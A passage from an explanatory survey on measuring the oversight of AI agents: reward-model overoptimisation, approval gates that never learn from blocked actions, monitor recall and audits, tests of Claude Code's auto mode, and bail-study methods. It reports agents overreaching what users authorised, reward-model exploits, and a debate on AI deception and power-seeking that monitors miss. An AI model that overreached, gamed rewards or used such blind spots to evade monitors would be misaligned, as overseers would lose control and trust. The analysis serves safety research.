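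*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a case with only five possible outputs, few enough to calculate every quantity exactly. The reward model overrates two poor outputs that the starting model rarely produces. At the start, the average true reward is about 0.31. Moderate optimisation raises it to about 0.67, because the good outputs become more likely while the overrated ones are still rare. Stronger optimisation shifts probability to the overrated outputs, and the average true reward falls to 0.40.

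In a second version, the largest error is the same size but affects an output that is already common, and the true reward declines from the start. Developers would probably notice that error in a small sample. The error on rare outputs is harder to notice because the early results look like success.

Training real models can produce the same curve. In one experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model using scores from medical checklists and tested it on a different set of health questions. A reference score that stood for true quality peaked at 31.2% around the 240th update and was lower after 600 updates, while the kind of score used in training kept rising, to 72%.

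Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, measured how badly a reward model can misjudge text. They took a model that ranked first on a public benchmark and used reinforcement learning to search for text it would score highly, whether or not the text made sense. They compared the results with answers from GPT-5 and with random strings of word fragments.

| Text | Average score |
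|---|---|
| Random fragments | −3.42 |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 |

All 800 responses from the second search scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Only a search for high scores exposed this mistake, because random fragments scored low. A developer who tested the reward model on random fragments would have concluded that it handled nonsense well.

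Ordinary training is less extreme than the search by Zhang and colleagues, which removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and could leave human language altogether. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), models trained too hard against a reward model often still write good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless or even useful to training, but that the usual test, how often it ranks two answers correctly, treats all mistakes as equally bad. The paper's revised tests usually predicted the trained model's performance better than the usual test did, but sometimes still predicted it poorly.

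Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the best evidence that a reward model can stay accurate as the model it trains changes. Their reward model estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 marked answers from other models, then left it fixed. During training, they recorded whether each answer was correct but did not use this in the updates, so they could measure the reward model's error on the 25,600 answers that the model being trained wrote as it changed.

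The judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same underlying language model. Training with the better judge raised accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training on the correct answers themselves (76.9%). The judge did less well when the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. It gave answers to those problems an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were correct.

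The result is encouraging, though the researchers work for the company that built the judge, and 100 updates may be too few for the worst errors to emerge. In *Rubric Dropout*, which used a very different set-up, quality was still rising after 100 updates. The larger obstacle for safety is that an overseer checking a reward model's score for a blocked deletion has no recorded outcome to compare it with, whereas mathematics problems have answer keys.

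Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of rating and retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the reference scores, though later rounds narrowed it less. Each round still covers only what the latest model produces, unless developers also ask for ratings of invented behaviour.

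### When a gate selects its own training data

An approval gate that learns from experience has a similar problem. Suppose a gate lets each new kind of command run ten times, and from then on blocks any kind whose recorded rate of damage is above 5%. A fairly safe kind that does damage 1% of the time has a 10% chance of doing damage at least once in its first ten runs. Its recorded rate would then be at least 10%, and the gate would block it for good. A dangerous kind that does damage 20% of the time has an 11% chance of doing none in its first ten runs. The gate would then keep allowing it, but later runs would soon do damage and the gate would block it.

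The gate is about as likely to wrongly allow a command as to wrongly block one, but it can correct only the first kind of mistake. A wrongly allowed command does some damage, but its outcomes expose the error, whereas a blocked command produces no outcomes to learn from. Over time, wrongly blocked commands accumulate, while the gate's records look excellent because the commands it still allows rarely cause damage.

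Wang and colleagues express this as a formula. If p(i) is the share of proposals of kind i and e(i) is the chance that the gate allows them, then

share of kind i in the training data ∝ p(i) × e(i).

When e(i) is zero, the gate never releases that kind of action, so it is missing from the data however often the agent proposes it. Choosing at random among the actions that pass the gate's threshold doesn't help, because actions below the threshold still have no chance of being released. A solution has to provide data on the blocked actions themselves, for example by deliberately releasing some of them at random.

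They describe the lost outcomes as missing not at random. If the gate's score depends only on recorded features, no hidden factor affects the decision, and the problem is more precisely a failure of overlap. In either case, retraining on the gate's own records can't repair the error.

Their advice to run doubtful actions when the gate's predictions are unreliable does not suit a safety gate. Their gate screens for usefulness, so running an action it rightly rejected only wastes some computation, whereas running one that a safety gate rightly rejected may cause the damage the gate was there to prevent.

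*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a lending example in which retraining on accepted cases ends as far from the right model as the set-up allows. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about, as when borrowers alter their behaviour to get approved. In this example the population doesn't change, so selective labels alone cause the failure.

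Every applicant in the example would repay. One recorded feature, x, is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The lender's model estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx), where its only parameter, θ, can range from 0 to B. The lender accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, because any higher value lowers the estimates for the 90%. Everyone's estimate is then 50%, so everyone gets a loan.

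Suppose the lender starts with any θ above zero. The 90% fall below the threshold, so the lender sees repayment records only for the 10%, all of whom repay. Retraining on those records raises θ to its maximum, because a higher θ makes the estimates for the 10% more accurate. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected ones 0.7%. The model looks almost perfect on the lender's records, yet it rejects nine out of ten good borrowers.

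The example depends on an unusually rigid model. If the model could also raise everyone's repayment estimate at once, the lender might well learn from the accepted applicants that people generally repay. The example proves that retraining can fail completely, but not how often it does.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a more realistic lender, using real data on credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, the lender made decisions on 100,000 applicants, their credit scores changed in response, and the lender retrained its model. When it retrained only on accepted applicants, it ended up with a different model than if it had seen every applicant's outcome. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A method that combined predictions with inverse propensity weights became very inaccurate, probably because a strict threshold gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance.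 A more cautious method, which allowed for bad outcomes among rejected applicants, came closest to the model trained on every outcome.

AI agents, like the simulation, respond to decisions. An agent tries something else after a refusal, so changing the gate also changes the commands the gate receives next. Even a perfect record of last month's proposals would not fully describe the new ones.

Selection also affects the standing instructions that people write for coding agents, such as "never commit to main", which tells the agent not to change the main copy of a program directly. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, note that records of past sessions show what the loaded instructions did, but usually not what a missing one would have done. The need for a missing instruction shows up only if its absence causes a failure and a reviewer notices the connection.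 They prove that deleting the instructions an agent most often ignores can remove a valuable rule and keep a harmful one. After someone deletes a safety rule, a lack of recorded failures is weak evidence that the agent didn't need it.

### Dangers that neither the AI nor its overseers consider

Some overseers hope to make up for not seeing the outcomes of untried actions by reading an AI system's reasoning or questioning it about its plans. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that this can miss the most important dangers. An AI system might pursue a plan with a disastrous side effect without ever thinking about the harm or about hiding it, so its reasoning would contain no deception for an overseer to find.

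Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI system is much less likely to seize a great deal of power if it isn't thinking about how to deceive people. People will be watching for attempts to take power, and the most obvious reason they would miss one is that the system was trying to hide it. He granted that a powerful enough system might not need to think about human resistance, just as people can build a house on an ant colony without considering how the ants will respond, but he thought this was a substantially less likely route to disaster than deliberate deception.

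Shlegeris also proposed asking the system, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. He expected many dangerous systems could answer correctly well before they were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

Wentworth had two objections. First, nobody knew how to train a system to translate such a question into a query about what it expects to happen, so its answer might have little to do with the plan's real effects. Second, people might be happy with a plan only because they would never notice what it had done. To prevent this, overseers would have to ask about effects they don't know to look for. He argued that when a plan comes from something more intelligent than its overseers, there will almost always be important questions they don't think to ask.

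Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead of people the AI system would be. Wentworth thought that even a modest lead would let the system ignore its overseers. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, answered that as long as people can turn a system off, it has to reject many easy plans, such as openly asking for more resources, because they would reveal its aims. Overseers might notice what causes it to reject them, either in its current reasoning or during training.

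Shlegeris's argument is stronger for a long campaign to gain power, which people would resist at many points, than for a single destructive accident, which can happen without the agent concealing anything. In the earlier example of the instruction to clear out old build files, an agent could delete a project's source code without considering that it might, and a reviewer who read all its reasoning would find only a plan to tidy up. Asking the agent "will this delete anything we can't replace?" might prevent the loss if the agent read the script before answering. But someone would first have to think of deletion as a risk of an instruction to rebuild a program.

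Deception may also be hard to detect. Shlegeris expected a dangerous system to think about deceiving people without saying so. Overseers would need to examine what happens inside the model or use another method that doesn't depend on its answers. Another participant in the discussion suggested rewarding a system for criticisms that make people unhappy with a proposed plan. This would let overseers hear about dangers they had not thought of, but he acknowledged that it could also reward persuasive objections to good plans.

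## How many harmful actions do approval gates and monitors miss?

Overseers who can't foresee every danger can still try to measure how well their safeguards work. The most useful measure is recall, the share of harmful actions that a safeguard catches. To calculate recall, overseers need to know how many harmful actions the safeguard missed, but reviewers usually look only at the actions it caught.

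### Why checking only flagged cases misleads

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with screening tests. Confirming a cancer may take a biopsy, and doctors seldom biopsy people whose scans look normal. Studies therefore leave out most of the cancers that scans miss, so the scans appear to detect a larger share of cancers than they do. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

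*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an imaginary screening programme of 500 patients, of whom 100 have abnormal scans and 400 have normal ones. Of the patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Only 40 of the patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. The scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, which suggests a recall of 91%.

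The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 out of 75 biopsies find cancer among patients with abnormal scans, about 67 of all 100 such patients probably have it. If 5 out of 40 do so among patients with normal scans, about 50 of all 400 probably have it. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. In general,

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of checked cases in each group that prove harmful.

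The formula assumes that outcomes are missing at random within each group, which is doubtful if doctors order biopsies for patients who have normal scans but worrying symptoms. Choosing the patients at random avoids this problem. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) repeats the standard advice to do so, but this is rarely practical. In the prostate-screening trial analysed in the paper, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted a suspicious area on his scan. For the other 220, the formula would give an estimate that either all or none had significant cancer, depending on that one man's result.

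The same bias affects checks on AI systems. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examines a language model that sorted 35,618 job advertisements into remote and on-site work. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but it would have seemed highly accurate under the usual check, which is to read a sample of the advertisements it marked as remote. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it found, because it overlooked remote work mentioned only once in a long advertisement, and long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs. Harmful sessions that a monitor misses may likewise differ in severity from those it catches.

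OpenAI had somewhat better evidence for a monitor that it ran on tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions. According to IT Brief UK, the company said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. Because these reports didn't depend on the monitor, they could have revealed cases it missed. But they measure the monitor's recall only for misbehaviour that employees notice, and both employees and the monitor could miss subtle misbehaviour.

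### What a random audit can show

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 agent sessions, and reviewers find that 400 of the flagged sessions were harmful. If they stopped there, the monitor's recall would appear to be 100%, because it flagged every harmful session they know about. The reviewers then check a random sample of 990 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions and find two harmful ones. They sampled 1 in 100 unflagged sessions, so the monitor probably missed about 200 harmful sessions. Its estimated recall is therefore about 400 out of 600, or 67%.

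This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two sessions. The 95% range is about 24 to 720 missed sessions, so recall could be from 36% to 94%. The table shows how much the estimate would change with one more or one fewer discovery.

| Harmful sessions found in the audit | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 52% to 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 42% to 99% |
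| 2 | 200 | 67% | 36% to 94% |
| 3 | 300 | 57% | 31% to 87% |
| 4 | 400 | 50% | 28% to 79% |

Medical studies have reported high accuracy on equally limited evidence. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of 435 women that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a self-administered test for a virus that causes cervical cancer. None of the women who tested negative and had a follow-up examination had the disease. One such case would have reduced the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the definitive test. The accuracy estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 patients who all had the definitive test.

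*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, checking flagged sessions, however many, can't rule out even the worst case, in which every unflagged session was harmful. It also proves that the number of unflagged sessions an auditor must read grows in proportion to N₀/m, where N₀ is the number of unflagged sessions and m is the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out. This holds however the auditor chooses which session to read next.

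A short calculation shows why. If m of the unflagged sessions are harmful, the chance that a random audit of n sessions finds none of them is about

(1 − m/N₀)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nm/N₀).

This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3N₀/m. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's recall is at least 90%, the auditor must rule out 45 or more misses, which means reading about 6,600 unflagged sessions and finding nothing harmful. A monitor with 95% recall, which had missed only 20 harmful sessions, would have a one in four chance of passing. To show a recall of 99%, the auditor would have to read about 45,000 sessions, nearly half of those the monitor left unflagged.

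A low rate of missed harm can also make a monitor sound better than it is. In the example, the monitor missed a third of the harmful sessions. Because only 0.6% of all sessions were harmful, the company could truthfully report that 0.2% of sessions were both harmful and missed.

### Making an audit go further

Auditors can find more misses with the same amount of reading by concentrating on sessions where misses are likely. Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and contain 180 of the 200 misses, while the other 90,000 had low scores and contain only 20. An auditor who reads 495 sessions from each group will find about ten misses in the near-threshold group and probably none in the low-scoring one.

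The auditor weights each group by its size to avoid exaggerating the number of misses. Each near-threshold session the auditor reads represents about 18 sessions, and each low-scoring one represents about 182. The typical error in the estimated number of misses is about 83, compared with about 140 for a simple random audit of the same size. A simple random audit would have to be nearly three times as large to be this precise.

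This *stratified* audit is less useful for ruling out a large number of misses. Even if none of the 495 low-scoring sessions checked is harmful, that group could still contain about 540 misses. Farahat had the same difficulty with job advertisements. Most of the uncertainty came from the largest unflagged group, where one sampled advertisement could represent 300.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used a stratified audit to test AI scanners that read records of agents' work and look for faults in the tests the agents were taking. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed faults of each kind. Even if one record in ten had a fault, a random sample would have needed about 1,000 records to yield that many, so they aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark and weighted the results.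 They still struggled to find enough confirmed faults. One scanner's estimated recall for broken tools was 74%, with a 95% range from 42% to 100%.

Smaller checks can reveal only large problems. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examined agents that do more than the user asked. One of its automated judges had an estimated recall of 100%, but the researchers had checked only ten cases, which they warned were too few to put a tight limit on its errors.

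Checking equal numbers from each group can give a less accurate estimate than checking in proportion to group size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a language model answered exam questions correctly, after grouping its answers by how confident it claimed to be. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points using equal numbers and 2.5 points using proportional numbers. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so using equal numbers put many of the checks in groups that hardly affected the total. In the monitoring example, equal numbers work well because nearly all the misses are in the smaller group.

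Companies could also ask another AI model to read the unflagged sessions, but when harm is rare, its false alarms could outnumber the real cases. If the model wrongly called 1% of harmless sessions harmful, it would raise nearly 1,000 false alarms among the 99,000 unflagged sessions and find at most 200 real cases. An auditor could subtract the expected number of false alarms, but would first need many human judgements to measure the model's error rate precisely. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on one exam. Even under favourable assumptions, only six needed fewer human judgements than checking a random sample of answers directly.

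Ideally, auditors should not know whether the monitor flagged a session, since that could affect how they judge it. They should also settle on a version of the monitor before looking at the audit results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if developers use the misses from an audit to improve a monitor, they need a fresh sample to measure the improved version.

### Real overreach in Claude Code

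An audit of a monitor can use what happened in each session, but nobody can see what an action blocked by a gate would have done. Tests of gates therefore usually count an action as dangerous if it goes beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it would have caused damage.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a test of the gate in Claude Code, which it calls *auto mode*. The gate missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Anthropic's agents had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be roughly 9% to 30%.

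The range doesn't include the uncertainty from how Anthropic found these actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. Such actions probably looked harmless or authorised, so the classifier might well have missed them too. The true miss rate for all overreach is therefore probably above 17%.

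Anthropic's account of the errors supports this suspicion. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an AI system to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. A hurried employee could make the same mistake and approve the action, which might then never enter the test.

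The gate's fast filter first blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked. The filter alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check reduced these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The gate may do somewhat worse on new cases, because Anthropic tuned the filter and compared alternative designs on the same kind of overreach data that it used to report the results.

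A random audit would avoid the selection problem but might be impractical. If one action in 10,000 overreaches and the gate misses 17% of these, only about one action in 59,000 is a miss, so auditors would have to read about 590,000 actions to find ten misses. Anthropic measured false alarms on a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would include about one case of overreach at that rate of overreach.

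### Planting dangerous commands

Testers can avoid verification bias by planting dangerous commands themselves. They know in advance which commands are dangerous, so they can count a miss even if nobody else notices it.

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the study's software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between the two sets of blocked commands can be calculated from other counts Anthropic published.

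| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

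This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more blatant dangers than people clicking through a long series of prompts. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting valuable work, since the testers weren't working on their own projects. People may also look more closely when software asks them less often. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, though this may be because plans need changing more often.

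Planted commands can't show how often dangerous commands arise in ordinary use. If a gate misses 11% of dangerous actions, it lets through 11 per million actions when one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and 1,100 per million when one in 100 is.

The measured recall also depends on which commands the testers plant. Suppose a gate catches 95% of blatant dangers but only 40% of ambiguous ones. In a test with nine blatant commands for every ambiguous one, its recall would be 89.5%. If half of the dangerous commands in real use were ambiguous, its recall would be only 67.5%.

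An independent test of auto mode in April 2026 shows how large this difference can be. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Agents working on these requests took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the gate's decisions with their own record of which actions were permissible. The gate missed 81% of the impermissible actions (95% range 74% to 87%).

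Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The classifier evaluated 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the impermissible ones and blocking 31.9% of the permissible ones. Ji and colleagues say their result differs from Anthropic's 17% because they tested a different kind of work. The August figure is also for a later version of the gate, which Anthropic had improved.

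OpenAI relies on invented cases to test a similar gate in its coding agent, Codex, because the company's own activity contains too few dangerous situations (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The gate blocked 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. This figure covers only actions that reach the gate. In the company's illustration of typical use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a restricted workspace and ran without review.

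### Comparing sessions that the safety system flagged

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a working company database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

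These percentages are shares of the sessions that the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the reported rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would then have a higher rate of known serious harm per session, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions were seriously harmful. The comparison also leaves out any harmful sessions that the system failed to flag.

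Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious damage, so those sessions could look worse even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping harmful actions. But auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to cause harm in each session. The figures therefore don't measure how much harm a particular user would avoid by switching. Anthropic could find out by assigning modes to users at random and auditing a random sample of sessions from each mode, including unflagged ones.

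### Labelling a random share of real decisions

Random checks can also become part of a system's training. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* and called it *counterfactual oversight*. The system keeps learning while it makes real decisions. People label a random sample of these decisions as good or bad after the system makes them, and the labelled decisions become training data. The system can't predict which decisions people will label, so it can't behave well only on those. Its average performance on a large enough labelled sample should therefore match its average performance on the rest.

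In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests that people might label as few as one decision in 100,000. For every decision, the system predicts what a person would say if asked and takes that prediction into account. People who are asked can answer long after the decision, so they have time to think carefully. This could avoid the fatigue that Anthropic saw in its testers, who had to respond to one prompt after another.

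If people applied this method to a gate, they would label some of its refusals as well as some of its approvals, so they could correct the gate when it wrongly blocked a safe command. Each label for a blocked command would still be only a judgement.

Rare harms are as hard to catch with this method as with audits. In the example of 100,000 sessions, labelling one session at random would have a 0.2% chance of including any of the 200 harmful sessions that the monitor missed. Christiano thinks capable systems would need few labels, because they could learn what people object to from other evidence. For example, a system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out that the person doesn't want it to drop them. This argument is weaker for dangers that people have never discussed.

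The method is also poorly suited to irreversible harm. A label that arrives after a disastrous action may stop the system from repeating it but can't prevent the first one. Wei Dai, who discussed the proposal in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), warned that a system built with the methods of the time might also perform very badly, and possibly malignly, while adjusting to new circumstances.

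## Can differences between reviewers reveal what the strict ones blocked?

People who label a blocked action as safe or dangerous are still guessing at what it would have done. But reviewers differ in strictness, and a lenient one will allow some actions that a strict one would block. If both receive the same mix of cases, the lenient reviewer's records show what happens when some of the kinds of actions the strict reviewer blocks are allowed. Researchers developed this idea in studies of bail, because many courts assign judges to defendants almost at random.

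### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced *contraction*, a method that compares an algorithm with human judges without estimating any missing outcomes. In this invented example, each judge hears 100 cases.

1. Find the most lenient judge. She releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and nine of them fail to appear in court.
2. Choose a stricter judge to compare with the algorithm. He releases 70 of his 100 defendants, and five fail to appear.
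3. Use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and treat the riskiest 20 as detained. That leaves 70, the same number as the strict judge released. Six of the 20 had failed to appear, so only three of the remaining 70 did.
4. Divide the failures by the whole caseload. The failure rate is 3% for the algorithm and 5% for the strict judge.

The court knows how all 90 defendants behaved, so the outcomes are still known when the algorithm cuts that group to 70. The failure rate is a share of all cases, and a judge can lower it just by detaining more people, so matching the release rates first makes the comparison fair.

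Contraction works even if the judges rely on facts missing from the file, because random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of hidden risks. Without random assignment, the results can be misleading. For example, if the lenient judge heard mostly minor cases, few of her defendants would fail to appear under any rule, and the algorithm would look better than it is. An analyst would also need about 1,500 cases per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3% and 5%. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and concluded that it was useful for comparing human decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

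The method can't show what the lenient judge's own detentions prevented, because nobody knows how the ten defendants she detained would have behaved. The 3% failure rate is for a combined rule, in which she detains ten people and the algorithm detains another 20. An algorithm deciding alone might release some of her ten. Suppose it ranks four of them among the safest 70 of all 100 defendants. It would then release those four instead of the four riskiest people released under the combined rule, one of whom failed to appear. Its failure rate would be between 2% and 6%, depending on how the four behaved, so it might do worse than the strict judge. This problem is smaller if the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone, or if she and the algorithm mostly agree about whom to detain.

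### Comparing two reviewers' mistakes

When defendants are assigned to judges at random, an analyst can also compare two judges' mistakes exactly, even though nobody can tell which detentions were mistakes. Suppose H out of every 100 defendants would fail to appear if released. H is unknown, but it is the same for both judges, apart from chance.

| Per 100 cases | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
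| Released and failed to appear | 9 | 5 |
| Detained, would have failed to appear | H − 9 | H − 5 |
| Detained, would have appeared | 19 − H | 35 − H |

The strict judge prevents four more failures to appear than the lenient judge and needlessly detains 16 more people. Both differences are the same for any value of H, because H cancels out in the subtraction. The strict judge's decisions are therefore better if a failure to appear is more than four times as bad as a needless detention.

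*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, turns this result into a way to test AI advice. Researchers randomly choose which cases come with an AI recommendation, and a person makes the final decision in every case. D'Amour points out that analysts who already compare release rates and failure rates need few new calculations. They mainly have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

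For an algorithm that has never made real decisions, the same data give only a range, but records from two groups of reviewers can narrow it. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to permissive and cautious loan officers, and a new system would approve 90 of every 100 applicants. Of every 90 such applicants they see, the permissive officers approve 80, ten of whom default, and the cautious officers approve 75, one of whom defaults. The permissive officers rejected ten of the 90, and nobody knows whether those ten would have repaid, so their records show that between 10 and 20 would default. The cautious officers' records show that about 74 would repay, which lowers the maximum to about 16. Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach uses only the most lenient decision-maker's records, so it would miss this improvement. According to D'Amour, nobody can narrow the range further without more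 assumptions about the officers.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated what would have happened if its predictions had guided the decisions. They dealt with selective labels using several statistical methods, including comparisons based on the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

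In one simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These gains depend on releasing some of the people whom judges had jailed. Lenient judges' records can support the estimates only for the kinds of people those judges released, so the estimates for people whom even lenient judges detained depend on assumptions.

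The researchers also considered the objection that judges have aims the algorithm ignores. A judge may care more about violent crime than about crime in general, or may want to avoid worsening racial inequality. The algorithm could then seem better only because the researchers judged it on the one thing it was built to predict. They replied that all categories of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for aims they could measure, but not for a judge who releases someone because jail would leave a child without a parent. Reviewers of AI agents also have other aims, and may refuse a harmless command because it is slow or does the wrong job. An analysis that counted only harm would treat such a refusal as a mistake.

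*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did at least as well. Judges see things that an algorithm doesn't, but this result suggests that any extra information these judges had rarely improved their decisions.

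### Estimating risk among people whom judges detain

If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the rate for defendants in general. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) use the idea of a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. No such judge existed in their data, so they estimated what the misconduct rate among her defendants would have been.

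They studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. The judges released 73% of defendants before trial. The researchers defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Judges worked rotating shifts, and defendants usually had their hearing soon after arrest, so police and lawyers could hardly predict which judge would hear a case. But judges could ask for certain days or shifts, so the researchers compared only judges who worked in the same courtroom at similar times. Within those groups, they found little relationship between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

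To estimate the missing judge's records, they extrapolated from judges with high release rates. In an invented example, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 15%, 17% and 19% of those they release. A straight line gives 21% at a release rate of 100%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a straight line. The most lenient judge's records alone show only that the rate for all defendants is between 17.1% and 27.1%, depending on how many of the tenth who were not released would have committed misconduct.

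Arnold and colleagues needed this rate to measure discrimination. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants whose cases came up at similar times and places. That gap could reflect differences in risk, so they estimated the average risk for each group, including people whom judges detained, and used it to compare defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. They found that 4.2 points of the gap, or 62%, remained among equally risky defendants. The main finding held when they extrapolated in other ways. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later used New York's judge assignments to correct prediction algorithms for missing outcomes, and found that the corrected algorithms were more accurate.

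Extrapolation is least reliable for cases that every judge treats alike. In New York, judges almost always denied bail for murder, kidnapping, arson and serious drug charges. These cases made up only about 0.8% of the sample, so even a completely wrong guess about them could change the overall misconduct rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. But if every reviewer blocks the same 0.8% of an AI agent's actions, and those include the ones that would erase a production database, that small group could account for most of the potential damage.

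### Learning from several decision-makers

The methods described so far evaluate existing decision-makers or algorithms. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) instead uses differences between decision-makers to train a new model. It treats the choice of decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, which changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. This approach requires that decision-makers differ in how they decide similar cases, that their assignment is unrelated to hidden risks, and that they affect what anyone observes only by allowing or refusing the case.

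For two reviewers, one lenient and one strict, a simple formula estimates the harm rate among all cases:

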